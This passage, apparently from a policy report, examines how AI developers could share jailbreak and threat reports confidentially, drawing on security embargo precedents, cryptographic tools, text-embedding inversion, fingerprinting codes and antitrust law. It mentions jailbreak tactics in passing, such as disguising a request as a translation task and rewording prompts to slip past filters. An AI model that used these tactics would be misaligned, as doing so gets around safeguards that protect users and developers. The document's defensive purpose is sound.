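| Entry+ | 24 hours | Members with no such duty |
| Advance Notification Service | 5 days | Experienced members with no such duty that share data on threats |
| Validate | Not published | Members with no such duty that Microsoft invites to test its guidance |

Applicants must disclose any duty to report vulnerabilities to third parties. Members must also send Microsoft reports 10 and 30 days after each update, listing the protections they built. These reports show whether a member uses the information, but a spy posing as a security company could fake them, though doing so would be tedious.

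The new limits depend on the laws a member must obey, so Microsoft could apply them without deciding who, if anyone, had leaked. Dakota Cary, a consultant at the security company SentinelOne, called this a "fantastic change". Eugenio Benincasa, who studies Chinese cyberattacks at ETH Zurich, noted that people had suspected leaks from MAPP for years, and thought unusual attention to Chinese hacking had pushed Microsoft to act. But customers of the affected companies will probably get their protection later than before.

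### When the law makes a member report

These limits come from Chinese rules on flaws in "network products". The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Public Security (Duan and Xie, 2021) jointly issued the rules on 12 July 2021, with effect from 1 September. One article of the rules requires a company that provides a network product to report a vulnerability in it to the industry ministry within two days, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*.

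According to research by Cary, cited in The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025), China's foreign intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security, can see anything companies report. A company that reports a flaw as the law requires can therefore supply it to people who might use it, even if the company never deals with a hacker.

Accounts differ on who must report vulnerabilities under the rule. Bloomberg described it as covering any company or researcher that finds one. Legal summaries describe a narrower duty. *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Mok, 2021) describes it as applying to providers for flaws in their own products. The law firm Garrigues adds that if the flaw is in another supplier's component, the provider must tell that supplier immediately. On this reading, a Chinese antivirus company that Microsoft warns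 about a SharePoint flaw wouldn't have to report it, because SharePoint isn't its product.

The Wire China found that 12 of 19 MAPP companies, presumably the Chinese ones, appear on public lists as "technical support units", which it presents as another possible route for information to reach the authorities. Cary, arguing more from incentives than from legal texts, thinks the Chinese members have to respond to what their government wants. These points make Microsoft's caution reasonable even if the narrow reading is right, but they don't show that any member passed anything on.

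The rule also can't explain the earlier cases. DPTech's breach came nine years before the rule, and the Exchange attacks came six months before it took effect. Microsoft did report in 2022 that Chinese hackers had used more previously unknown flaws once the rule was in force. That fits both the theory that the state passes reports on to hackers and a general growth in Chinese hacking.

The two-day deadline shows what Microsoft gains by shortening the notice. Suppose a member must report every flaw it hears about and waits the full two days. Its government would learn of the flaw three days before the fix if Microsoft gave five days' notice, but only after the fix was public if Microsoft gave six hours' notice. A member that reported at once would give its government a head start of a few hours, but that is little time to build an attack without a proof of concept.

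Even the narrow reading could be a problem for AI developers, because a jailbreak reported by one developer may also work on the recipient's own model, whereas a SharePoint flaw is a defect in Microsoft's product. If the rule treats a model as a network product, a Chinese developer that received a rival's warning and confirmed that its own model was vulnerable would have two days to tell the ministry. Short notice would be less useful to AI developers than it is to Microsoft, because a jailbreak may have no fix that ends the danger.

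### An embargo that held, and a secret that didn't

In early 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the Domain Name System, or DNS, which translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. The flaw let an attacker plant false addresses and send people to a fake version of their bank's website. It was in the design of DNS, so it affected products from many companies.

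Sixteen people met at Microsoft's headquarters on 31 March to plan a response to Kaminsky's DNS flaw. They and the companies they brought in kept it secret for 99 days, until Microsoft, Cisco and many others released their fixes together on 8 July. This is one of the largest embargoes known to have held to its planned date. Each company had its own product to repair, so a company that leaked the flaw would have harmed itself too. The fix also didn't reveal Kaminsky's particular method. It made DNS servers less likely to accept forged replies of any kind, so people who examined it could tell only that forgery was the problem.

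Kaminsky then tried to keep the method secret for about another month, until a conference in early August, so that network operators could install the fixes. He asked other researchers not to speculate in public. Some doubted that the flaw was new, so he explained it privately to a few, including people at the security firm Matasano. On 21 July Thomas Dullien, a researcher whom Kaminsky hadn't briefed, published a guess that was largely right. Matasano then posted a full explanation that it had prepared in advance. It quickly took the post down and apologised, but others had already copied it, and attack code was public within days.

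The second secret lasted 13 days. Matasano's post is a proven leak by a briefed firm, though apparently an accidental one. It confirmed Dullien's guess, but it may have ended the secrecy only a few days early, since he had nearly worked out the method on his own. Kaminsky had told Matasano the method only because he needed its support in a public argument, so the leak came from outside the companies making repairs.

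Spectre and Meltdown became public earlier than planned, though no breach of confidentiality is on record. These flaws affected the processors in most computers and let one program read another's data. Google researchers reported them to the chip makers Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017, and the companies agreed to publish on 9 January 2018. They had to publish on 3 January instead.

Outsiders had worked out the flaw from the fix. Programmers develop Linux in public, and in late 2017 they were rushing through a large change to how it separates its own memory from that of programs. The change slowed computers down, which Linux developers would normally resist, so observers inferred that it must be fixing something serious in the hardware. In late December an AMD engineer explained publicly that his company's chips didn't need the change, and in doing so described the kind of behaviour at fault.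 The press had the outline of the story by 2 January 2018.

Keeping a secret of this size for seven months was an achievement, and it came out only six days earlier than planned. Those six days still mattered to some operating-system makers that were outside the group and had no fix ready. The case is the best precedent for the worry that an AI developer's visible fix could reveal a jailbreak.

### A two-week limit

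The linux-distros list has stricter admission rules than most, and it also limits how long its members must keep a flaw secret. Anyone who reports a flaw to the list must agree that it will be made public within 14 days, preferably within seven. The details are then posted to the public oss-security list.

Vendor-sec, an earlier list for Linux makers that stored secrets for longer, closed in 2011 after a break-in, although no member had leaked anything. Its administrator found that an intruder had broken into the server and could have been reading members' reports. When he told the members, the intruder came back and wrecked the installation. Linux-distros, which replaced vendor-sec, encrypts each message separately for each recipient. Its time limit also means that an intruder would find few flaws that are still secret.

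At a constant leak rate, a secret kept for 14 days has about a sixteenth of the risk of leaking of one planned to last 222 days, as Spectre and Meltdown were. But the list's 14-day limit works partly because people report flaws that take longer to fix elsewhere first. They can report a flaw in the Linux kernel to its developers and tell the list only when a fix is nearly ready, so the two weeks cover just the last stage of the work.

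A group of AI developers could adopt the same 14-day limit for flaws that its members can repair quickly. If a jailbreak has no full fix, though, the limit would force the group to publish prompts that still work. The group could instead publish a general description after 14 days and keep the prompts secret, but it would then have to protect them indefinitely.

### Unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview

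The best-known failure of a closed AI scheme so far involved access to a model, not shared reports about flaws. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing and restricted Claude Mythos Preview to a group of more than 40 companies, but a small group of outsiders gained access the same day (Security Boulevard, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Cybersecurity Tool*, 2026).

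Bloomberg broke the story on 21 April, citing a person familiar with the matter who supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The outsiders had met in a private online forum. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that job gave the group part of the access it needed. The group then guessed the model's online location. According to Fortune (2026), the guess drew on information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company.

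Anthropic had planned to keep the model restricted indefinitely, but the restriction failed within a day. Anthropic told reporters that it was investigating access through an outside supplier's systems, and The Next Web (2026) reported that the company had found no evidence of the problem spreading beyond them. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre (Cal-CSIC), later reported Anthropic's statement that it had revoked the access. The access itself is therefore well established, but other details come only from Bloomberg's source, including the claim that the group had used the model regularly but not for cyberattacks.

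None of these accounts describes anyone obtaining the vulnerabilities that Glasswing's partners had found, so the incident isn't evidence about how well the partners keep each other's secrets. It does show that an outsider can get around a vetted group without corrupting any of its members. The 40 companies may all have followed the rules, since the incident depended on both a supplier's employee and an older leak from a different company. A developer's reports could leak in the same way if its contractors have access to the folder where its safety team keeps them.

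There is no public evidence that Anthropic noticed the group before Bloomberg asked about it. If it did not, the group went unnoticed for two weeks even though Anthropic could, in principle, see every request to the system.

### The leaks that nobody counts

The known cases overrepresent clumsy leaks, because each became known through someone who was careless or talkative. DPTech's case began with code on a public website that still contained Microsoft's reference number. Matasano published its post under its own name, and someone told Bloomberg about Mythos. A spy who used a report against a few carefully chosen targets and then deleted it would leave no such evidence, and the victims would probably assume that the attackers had found the flaw themselves.

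People can also suspect a leak where there was none. After 2012, anyone who saw an attack on a Microsoft product before the flaw was fixed had a reason to suspect MAPP, especially its Chinese members. But Microsoft fixes many flaws every month and warns members about them beforehand, so over the years some attacks were bound to begin between a warning and a fix by chance.

Successes are missing from the record too. MAPP has sent out warnings every month since 2008, and they have almost never led to a news story. Groups rarely write publicly about an embargo that held. The DNS embargo is an exception, mostly because the flaw was famous and the later leak made people curious about what had happened before it.

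MAPP's history allows a very rough estimate of a leak rate. Suppose it had 80 members throughout the 17 years to 2025, each month's warnings counted as one secret, and members held each secret for one day before the fix. They would have spent 16,320 member-days, or about 45 member-years, holding secrets. One proven leak in that time is a rate of about 2.2 per cent per member per year. The table applies such rates to a group of six companies that must keep one secret for a year.

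| Assumed notice each month | Chance of a leak, counting only 2012 | Chance of a leak, counting 2012, 2021 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 13% | 33% |
| 5 days | 3% | 8% |

The results differ by a factor of more than ten, depending on how long members typically held the secrets and whether the two suspicions are correct. All of them would be too low if some leaks went unnoticed. They could be too high for AI developers, because a group of 80 security companies in many countries is harder to vet than six large American firms. Also, the 2012 code surfaced after the fix, so it may have leaked when members were less careful because the embargo was over.

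Even so, the estimate shows why MAPP's record of one proven leak in 17 years may not carry over to jailbreaks. That record is excellent for secrets that must be kept for a day, but the same members might do much worse if they had to keep secrets for a year, as they may have to with jailbreaks. In the earlier example of two developers exchanging reports, the exchange stopped being worthwhile at an 8 per cent chance of a leak, which is within the table's range.

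Outsiders can't yet compare the Frontier Model Forum's exchange with MAPP, because they don't know how many reports the Forum's members have shared. They also can't tell whether the exchange has kept every secret or has had leaks that nobody noticed.

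## Technical means of limiting and tracing disclosure

The older groups relied mainly on members keeping their promises. Technical tools can reduce that reliance. Some let members compare or test information without handing it over, so that a recipient has less to leak. Others mark each reader's copy, so that the group can find out whose copy was leaked.

### Hashed lists

The simplest way to reveal less is to share hashes. A hash function turns any input into a string of fixed length. The same input always produces the same string, and nobody can calculate the input from the string. Suppose developer A has a list of 5,000 internet addresses that attackers use, a kind of cyber-threat indicator that Frontier Model Forum members may share. A could send developer B only the hashes. B would hash the addresses that connect to its own service and look for matches. In principle, B would learn nothing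 about the rest of A's list.

Security teams faced a similar problem long before AI developers did. *Privacy Aware Sharing of IOCs in MISP* (Jacquet, 2017) is about MISP, an open-source platform where organisations share indicators of attacks. Members wanted to check their own records against the shared lists offline, but the need to keep the data private made this difficult.

Hashing fails when there are few possible inputs, because B can hash them all and see which results are on A's list. IPv4, the older and still common type of internet address, has 32 binary digits, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible addresses. A computer that calculates 10 million hashes a second can hash them all in about seven minutes. libtorrent's *DHT security*, a post from a file-sharing software project, treats hashing every 32-bit number as a feasible experiment.

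A slower hash helps a little. *Proposal xyz : Count Unique IP addresses in an anonymous way* (Kadianakis, 2017) quotes a suggestion from another developer of the Tor anonymity network to combine the address with a secret key and make each hash slow to compute. In a sharing group, every recipient needs the key to check its own addresses, so the key protects the addresses only from outsiders. If each hash took a tenth of a second, trying every address would take one processor nearly 14 years, but a thousand processors would need only five days. An honest member with a million addresses to check would need 28 hours on one processor.

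Email addresses are harder to list in full, but B could try the billions that have appeared in past data breaches. Hashing works well for a long jailbreak prompt, which nobody could guess word for word.

### Comparing two lists without exchanging them

Private set intersection lets two parties find the items their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. OpenMined's *Private set intersection with Diffie-Hellman* explains a version based on Diffie-Hellman, a method two people can use to agree on a secret key even if someone is listening.

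Suppose A and B each have a list of accounts they have blocked for abuse. Both use the same hash function to turn each account's email address into a number. Each then raises its numbers to a secret power of its own (*a* for A, *b* for B), which disguises or "blinds" them. They exchange the blinded numbers, and each raises the numbers it receives to its own secret power. An account on both lists ends up as the same number, because the order of the two powers doesn't matter: (*h*ᵃ)ᵇ = (*h*ᵇ)ᵃ.

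In this small example, A's secret power is 3 and B's is 5. After each multiplication they keep only the remainder from dividing by 23.

| Account | Whose list | Number from the hash | After the owner's power | After both powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | A | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Q | A | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Q | B | 3 | 13 | 12 |
| R | B | 6 | 2 | 8 |

The two 12s show that account Q is on both lists. B has seen 8 and 4 from A, but without A's secret power it can't tell which accounts they stand for. B could try every power with numbers this small, but real systems use numbers so large that this is impractical. B also can't test guesses as it could with plain hashes, because it can't blind a guess the way A would.

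The exchange still reveals some information. *Experimenting with fast private set intersection* (De Cristofaro and Tsudik, 2012) describes an ideal version in which one party learns only the items in common and the other learns only the length of the first party's list. In the example above, each party also sees the length of the other's list, and so learns how much abuse its rival has detected. A also learns from a match that a particular person has an account with B. If B shuffles A's numbers before returning them, A learns only how many accounts match.

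A party can also cheat by adding guesses to its list. *Authenticated Private Set Intersection* (2025) points out that a dishonest participant who can list every possible item can submit them all and learn the other party's whole list. It proposes making participants verify their inputs. A simpler precaution is to limit the length of each list. At 10,000 entries a week, A would need more than 8,000 years to submit every IPv4 address. Someone who holds a list of hashes faces no such limit, since they can keep guessing without the sender's help.

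Google uses a related protocol for advertising. *On Deploying Secure Computing* (Ion, Kreuter and colleagues, 2019) describes two parties who each hold a list of user identifiers, and one list also has a number for each user. The parties learn how many users are on both lists and the sum of those users' numbers. According to *Private Intersection-Sum Protocols with Applications to Attributing Aggregate Ad Conversions*, the version in use blinds the identifiers twice, as in the example, and the main expense is sending data rather than computing.

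The same calculation would suit developers who suspect that a distiller is dividing its requests among them. A could submit 500 suspicious accounts and learn that 80 of them also use B and have sent B 2.4 million requests in total. That would be enough to justify a joint investigation, and neither company would have named a customer. But the method finds only exact matches, so it would miss a distiller that registers with a different email address at each company.

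### Reworded jailbreaks and text embeddings

Exact matching is even less useful for jailbreaks, because attackers constantly reword prompts, often just to get past a filter. If A's prompt begins "Translate the following story" and an attacker sends B "Please translate this story", the hashes differ and B finds no match, even though the trick is the same.

Cryptographers are developing "fuzzy" versions of private set intersection that match items that are close but not identical. *Efficient Fuzzy Private Set Intersection from Secret-shared OPRF* (2026) describes one. To use such a method on prompts, developers would first need a way to measure how close two texts are.

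The usual measure is an embedding, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers that a model produces to represent a text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so B could recognise a reworded jailbreak by comparing embeddings. Sending B only the embeddings might not keep A's prompts secret, even though the numbers look meaningless to a reader.

Researchers have shown that this is unsafe. Early attacks recovered only an unordered set of words, according to *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025). In 2023, a method called vec2text recovered 92 per cent of passages of 32 tokens (words or parts of words) exactly in its most successful setting. It trains one model to guess the text from the embedding and another to improve the guess by repeatedly embedding it and comparing the result with the original embedding.

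In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tried vec2text on newer commercial embeddings of texts of 60 to 80 characters. From one OpenAI model's embeddings, they recovered 47.4 per cent of health-related instructions and 24.5 per cent of general instructions exactly, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces. They recovered fewer code snippets. Training the attack took about two and a half days on five graphics processors, which any AI developer could easily afford.

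These results come from a single training run for each embedding model, and most jailbreaks are longer than 80 characters. Recovery might be worse for long prompts, or ones that depend on strange strings of symbols. But if a jailbreak works by disguising a request as a translation exercise, an approximate version would be enough to show an attacker how it works.

Other attacks need less preparation. *ALGEN* (2025) presents one that works with only a few leaked examples. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) describes a method that needs no separate training for each embedding model. On emails from the energy company Enron, the method recovered sensitive information more than 80 per cent of the time for every model tested. The paper concludes that a leak of embeddings "should be thought of as leaking the underlying documents".

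*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) compares reconstruction attacks that all need either access to the embedding model or some leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. This requirement would protect a stolen database from a thief who couldn't use the model, but it gives no protection within a sharing group, because B must use the same model as A to compare its prompts with A's. Adding random noise to the embeddings weakens vec2text, but it also makes genuine matches harder to recognise.

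### Testing a model without handing over the attack

A developer mostly wants to know whether a rival's jailbreak works on its own model. If the intermediary runs the test, the developer can learn this without comparing lists. Developer A would give its prompts to the intermediary, which would try them on developer B's model and send B a score and a general description of what failed.

The hub would have to repeat each prompt. If a jailbreak works in one attempt in four, five attempts will all fail about 24 per cent of the time, and the hub would need 11 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success.

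However, if the hub sends the prompts to B's ordinary service, B's staff can read them in the logs. B could promise not to look, but A would again be relying on a promise. To keep the prompts from B, the hub has to run B's model on a machine that B doesn't control, and B may be even less willing to share its model than A is to share its prompts.

A clean room is meant to solve this problem. It is a controlled environment where people can run agreed analyses on confidential material but can't take it away. It can be a physical room where B's engineers read A's report without phones or laptops. They couldn't memorize 5,000 prompts, but they could still remember a simple trick.

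The digital version uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. Each company first gets a signed statement from the processor identifying the program it is running, to confirm that the program will release only the score. B then loads its model in encrypted form, and A loads its prompts. This gives more assurance than a promise, but both companies have to trust the chip's maker and the program's design. The test must also include B's filters, since a jailbreak that works on the bare model may fail against the complete product.

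Even a score can leak the prompts if B is dishonest. B could alter its model so that it fails whenever a prompt contains the word "translate" and passes otherwise. B could then learn from the score whether A's prompts use that word. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish more than a million possibilities, so the hub would have to limit how often B can test and how detailed the scores are.

Even if B is honest, a score doesn't show its engineers what to fix. If they can't find the flaw from a general description, A has to decide whether to give them the prompts after all. Clean rooms therefore work best as a first test of which companies need a report.

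### Marking each reader's copy

The group can make leaks of a report easier to trace by giving each reader a slightly different copy. The report's author picks places where either of two versions would do, such as "big" or "large", "30" or "thirty", or the order of two examples. Each choice doubles the number of distinct copies, so six choices give 64 copies and seven give 128, enough for the 120 readers in the earlier example. *Discrete Distributions in the Tardos Scheme, Revisited* (Laarhoven and de Weger, 2013) explains that about log₂ *n* variations are enough to find one leaker among *n* readers.

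If the two versions at each place are labelled 0 and 1, reader 45 gets the copy 0101101, which is 45 in binary. If that copy appears on a public website, the group can trace it to reader 45. In the 2012 leak from Microsoft's programme, a mark of this kind would have pointed to a member, and not only to Microsoft as the reference number did.

A leaker can remove every mark by retelling the report in their own words. If the leaker copies out a single prompt, only marks inside that prompt survive, and the report's author has to check that each marked version of the prompt still works as a jailbreak. A mark also shows which copy leaked but not who leaked it, since a thief may have stolen the copy from an honest reader.

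Whoever makes the copies could also frame someone. If A makes them, it could publish B's copy and accuse B of leaking it. The intermediary is a better choice because it has less reason to harm a member, but B would still have to trust it.

### When two readers compare copies

Boneh and Shaw, in *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data*, examined what happens when readers work together. By comparing their copies, they can find the places that differ and change them to hide who they are. Suppose readers 45 and 46 do this:

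| Copy | Versions at the seven places |
|---|---|
| Reader 45 | 0101101 |
| Reader 46 | 0101110 |
| The copy they leak | 0101111 |

They find two differences and pick version 1 at both places. The result is reader 47's copy, so the group accuses an innocent person. Readers 45 and 82 could produce the copy of anyone in the group, because reader 82's copy, 1010010, differs from reader 45's at every place.

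Codes that resist this depend on what Boneh and Shaw called the marking assumption, which is that colluders can't detect a mark where all their copies agree, so they leave it unchanged. In the example, the first five digits survive. The assumption is reasonable for a film, where the marks may be invisible, but doubtful for a text, because two readers who know about the marks can rewrite every sentence.

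Even under the marking assumption, no code can identify a colluder with complete certainty. If a leaked copy has, at each place, the version that at least two of three readers received, any two of those readers could have made it. Where their copies agree, the leaked copy matches both, and where they differ, the pair could choose either version. No reader belongs to all three possible pairs, so nobody can be certain that any particular reader is guilty.

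At best, a group can make mistakes rare. Tardos (2003), in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes*, described a code that does this with a length proportional to *c*² ln(*n*/*ε*), where *c* is the largest number of colluders it must withstand, *n* is the number of readers and *ε* is the acceptable chance of an error. Boneh and Shaw's code needed roughly the square of that length. Tardos also proved that no code can be shorter than his by more than a constant factor.

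That factor matters a lot for a short document. Tardos's factor was 100, and later researchers found much smaller ones. The table gives the number of places needed for 120 readers, two colluders and a 1 per cent chance of error.

| Code | Length | Places needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tardos, 2003 | 100*c*²⌈ln(*n*/*ε*)⌉ | 4,000 |
| Laarhoven and de Weger (2011), in *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* | 23.79*c*² ln(*n*/*ε*) | 894 |
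| Nuida, Fujitsu and colleagues (2009), in *An improvement of discrete Tardos fingerprinting codes* | Calculated separately for each *c* | About 126 |

Thousands of places are therefore needed only with the original constant. The code by Nuida and colleagues is also the easiest to understand when there are two colluders. The intermediary tosses a coin for every reader at each of the 126 places to decide which version that reader gets. When a copy leaks, each reader scores +1 wherever their copy matches it and −1 wherever it doesn't. An innocent reader's copy matches only by chance, so their score will probably be within about 30 of zero. Two colluders have identical versions at about 63 places, where both gain a point. At the other places, one gains a point and the other loses one. Their scores add up to about 126, so at least one of them scores about 63 or more and stands out.

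If an author can find one harmless choice of wording in every ten words, a 500-word report offers 50 places to mark a copy. That is plenty for catching a lone leaker but well short of the 126 needed to catch two colluding readers out of 120. Giving one copy to each of six firms instead hardly helps, because the number of places needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of copies. Two colluding firms would still require about 93. Four colluders out of 120 readers would require about 720.

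A collection of several hundred jailbreaks could hold 126 marks if each prompt had one. But if colluders published only ten of the prompts, the group would have only ten marks to examine.

The shortest code also always accuses the reader with the highest score, even if everyone's score is low. It would therefore name a reader even if an intruder had stolen the unmarked original from the intermediary. Tardos's code accuses only readers whose scores pass a threshold, so it can accuse nobody. A group of competitors should prefer a threshold, since a false accusation could end the exchange. Nuida and colleagues did make their code more tolerant of changes to the marks that colluders aren't supposed to be able to detect. In an example with 200 readers, about 30 extra places let it withstand changes to roughly one in 200 of those marks, which allows for a few accidental edits but not for a rewrite.

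### What developers use, and what each tool protects

As of December 2026, there seems to be no documented case of AI developers using any of these tools to share warnings with each other, though some may do so privately. In February the Frontier Model Forum announced that it aimed to establish more "secure, structured pathways" for information about threats, but it didn't say what technology these would use. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), experts from industry, government and civil society ranked the work that still needs doing on AI security. They placed better information sharing second in importance and the use of secure enclaves fourth. The proposal for enclaves is mainly about protecting models, code and data, not about testing one company's model with another's prompts.

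The tools also protect different kinds of confidentiality.

| Tool | Content secrecy | Source anonymity | Restricted use | Embargo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashed lists | Only for items nobody can guess | Only if an intermediary sends them | Partly, since recipients can do little except look for matches | Little help |
| Private set intersection | Yes, except for matches and list lengths | No, since the two parties know each other | Yes for items that don't match | Little help |
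| Embeddings | No | Only if an intermediary sends them | No | No |
| Clean room or test by the hub | Yes, if the recipient can't read the prompts or probe for them | Yes, if the hub hides who supplied the prompts | Yes, while the prompts stay inside | Partly |
| Individually marked copies | Only as a deterrent | No | Only if the misuse exposes a copy | Only as a deterrent |

Private set intersection is the best choice for lists of accounts and addresses, and is mature enough for developers to adopt now. For jailbreaks, a test run by the hub gives the most protection, but it requires a difficult negotiation over access to models. Marked copies are easy enough to use for any report that people have to read, though they work mainly against careless people and lone leakers. None of these tools can stop a recipient from describing a flaw in general terms before the agreed date, or an outsider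 from noticing a visible fix, so an embargo still depends on members keeping their promises.

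## What the law permits, protects and forces into the open

Members of a sharing group can choose their own labels, contracts and technical tools, but must use them within the law. US antitrust law limits what competitors may tell each other. A 2015 law protects companies that exchange information about cyber threats, though it may not cover every jailbreak. Courts, regulators and state governments can demand information that a member has promised to keep confidential.

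### Why conversations between rivals attract scrutiny

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, courts treat price fixing and agreements to restrict output as illegal *per se*, so companies can't defend them by pointing to good effects. They judge most other cooperation under the "rule of reason", weighing its benefits to competition against the harm.

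Rivals can collude just by exchanging information. Suppose developers A and B could each launch a new model in March but would rather wait until June to avoid rushing. If neither knows the other's plans, both launch in March for fear of losing customers. But if they tell each other they plan to launch in June, both can safely wait, and customers get the models three months later even though neither company has promised anything.

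In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce antitrust law, issued a statement on sharing cybersecurity information. According to a legal analysis published by Mondaq, they considered properly designed sharing unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They were referring to technical information, such as the traces that identify an attack and the measures that stop it, as distinct from information about prices, output, costs, customers or strategic plans. The analysis describes the 2015 law as background to the statement, but the statement came 20 months earlier and interprets ordinary antitrust law, so companies could still rely on it if the 2015 law expired.

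Sharing a jailbreak fits the 2014 statement well. The agencies were thinking of attacks on computer networks, not AI models, but working jailbreak prompts are technical information, and a rival can use them to fix its product without learning anything about the sender's prices or plans.

Data about distillation includes internet addresses and request patterns that reveal a distiller and resemble the traces of an attack. It also includes customer information, such as the names of paying accounts and the amounts they buy. The antitrust risk grows if developers agree to cut off the same customer, because a joint refusal to deal can be an illegal boycott. Developers take less risk if they share the technical traces and each company decides for itself what to do. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's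 antitrust division, declined to comment specifically on the developers' joint effort against distillation.

The statement gives no assurance that developers can lawfully share release dates, because these are strategic plans. Developers rarely need to share them. Developer A can warn that a flaw affects its next model without giving the launch month. An intermediary that removes such details from reports lowers the legal risk and protects A's business.

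The Frontier Model Forum's third category, capabilities of concern, is harder to classify under antitrust law. The Mondaq analysis places discussions of model capabilities, release timing and training investment closer to the limit of what the law permits. Reports in this category also reveal how far ahead of its competitors the sender is, so they probably carry more antitrust risk than reports in the other two.

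### The dispute over pacing

In autumn 2026 a public argument about antitrust and AI safety began over a different kind of cooperation. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on developers to slow down, partly by coordinating with one another. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reported that he acknowledged the antitrust problem and wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman welcomed a federal framework but said companies didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption to start work.

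Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported a larger request, in which AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called this "moat-digging". He suspected companies of wanting both regulation and an exemption because together they would keep smaller competitors out.

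Officials from both parties doubted that safety work needed an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who by then ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law could accommodate it and invited developers to bring him specific concerns. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under President Biden, argued that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety and security. Lina Khan, Biden's FTC chair, said there was no AI exemption from existing laws. These views are encouraging for companies that share jailbreaks, but courts don't have to follow them.

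On 18 September, four private plaintiffs who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, in a federal court in California, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They claim that the companies agreed to slow development, mainly through Amodei's essay and his rivals' public replies on the same day, and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less.

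Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported that the plaintiffs object only to companies agreeing to slow down, not to a company slowing down on its own. They will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and public support for an essay may not be enough. Even a weak case can worry a company, because federal law triples the damages in private antitrust suits. If 10 million subscribers had each lost $5 a month for a year, the tripled award would be $1.8 billion.

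The press accounts of the suit don't mention the exchange of vulnerabilities, which the law treats very differently from an agreement to delay launches. If developer A warns developer B about a jailbreak, and B decides to delay its launch until it has a fix, B has made its own decision with better information. If A and B agree that neither will launch until both have a fix, they have restricted output, and a court might not let them defend the agreement on safety grounds.

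The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, claiming that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court held that an industry can't defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Developers who share jailbreaks don't need that argument, because sharing helps each company improve its product while they continue to compete.

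Some practices fall between the two. An embargo should be fairly easy to defend because it delays the publication of a flaw, not the sale of a product. An agreement to deploy fixes on the same day also has a clear security purpose, but it would be safer if it covered only the fix and kept the delay short.

Excluding companies from a group can also raise antitrust concerns. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a Substack commentary by aicentral, argues that companies that help set a safety threshold gain influence over when a competitor's model can reach the market. It also cites an argument that Project Glasswing might violate the Sherman Act because members got exclusive access to a powerful model. The same objection could apply to a sharing group whose warnings gave members a real advantage over developers that couldn't join. Publishing admission criteria and applying them consistently would make the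 group easier to defend.

### Meetings with the president's signature

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Most of the one-page document covers controls and audits within each company. According to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*, it also commits the companies to meet regularly. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes a further commitment to "establish standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems".

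That line shows that the White House wants competitors to talk about safety, but it isn't the waiver Amodei asked for. The accord is voluntary, and a president can't exempt companies from the Sherman Act by signing a statement with them. If the companies used one of these meetings to agree on release dates, subscribers could still sue. The published accounts also don't describe any arrangement for sharing vulnerabilities, and two of the Forum's members, Amazon and Microsoft, didn't sign.

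### The missing guidance

In December 2024, the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which they had issued in 2000. The 2014 statement on cybersecurity is a separate document. In February 2026 the agencies asked for public comments on a replacement for the guidelines by 24 April, according to Winston & Strawn's *FTC And DOJ Request Public Comments* (2026). The Justice Department named information and data sharing as a possible topic. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) noted that the agencies were still working on the update in July.

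A group that can't wait for general guidance can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a specific plan. In 2000, it told the Electric Power Research Institute that it did not intend to challenge a plan for energy companies to exchange cybersecurity information. The agencies relied on that letter when they wrote the 2014 statement. The Forum could submit its own rules for review, though it might have to publish more about them than it has so far.

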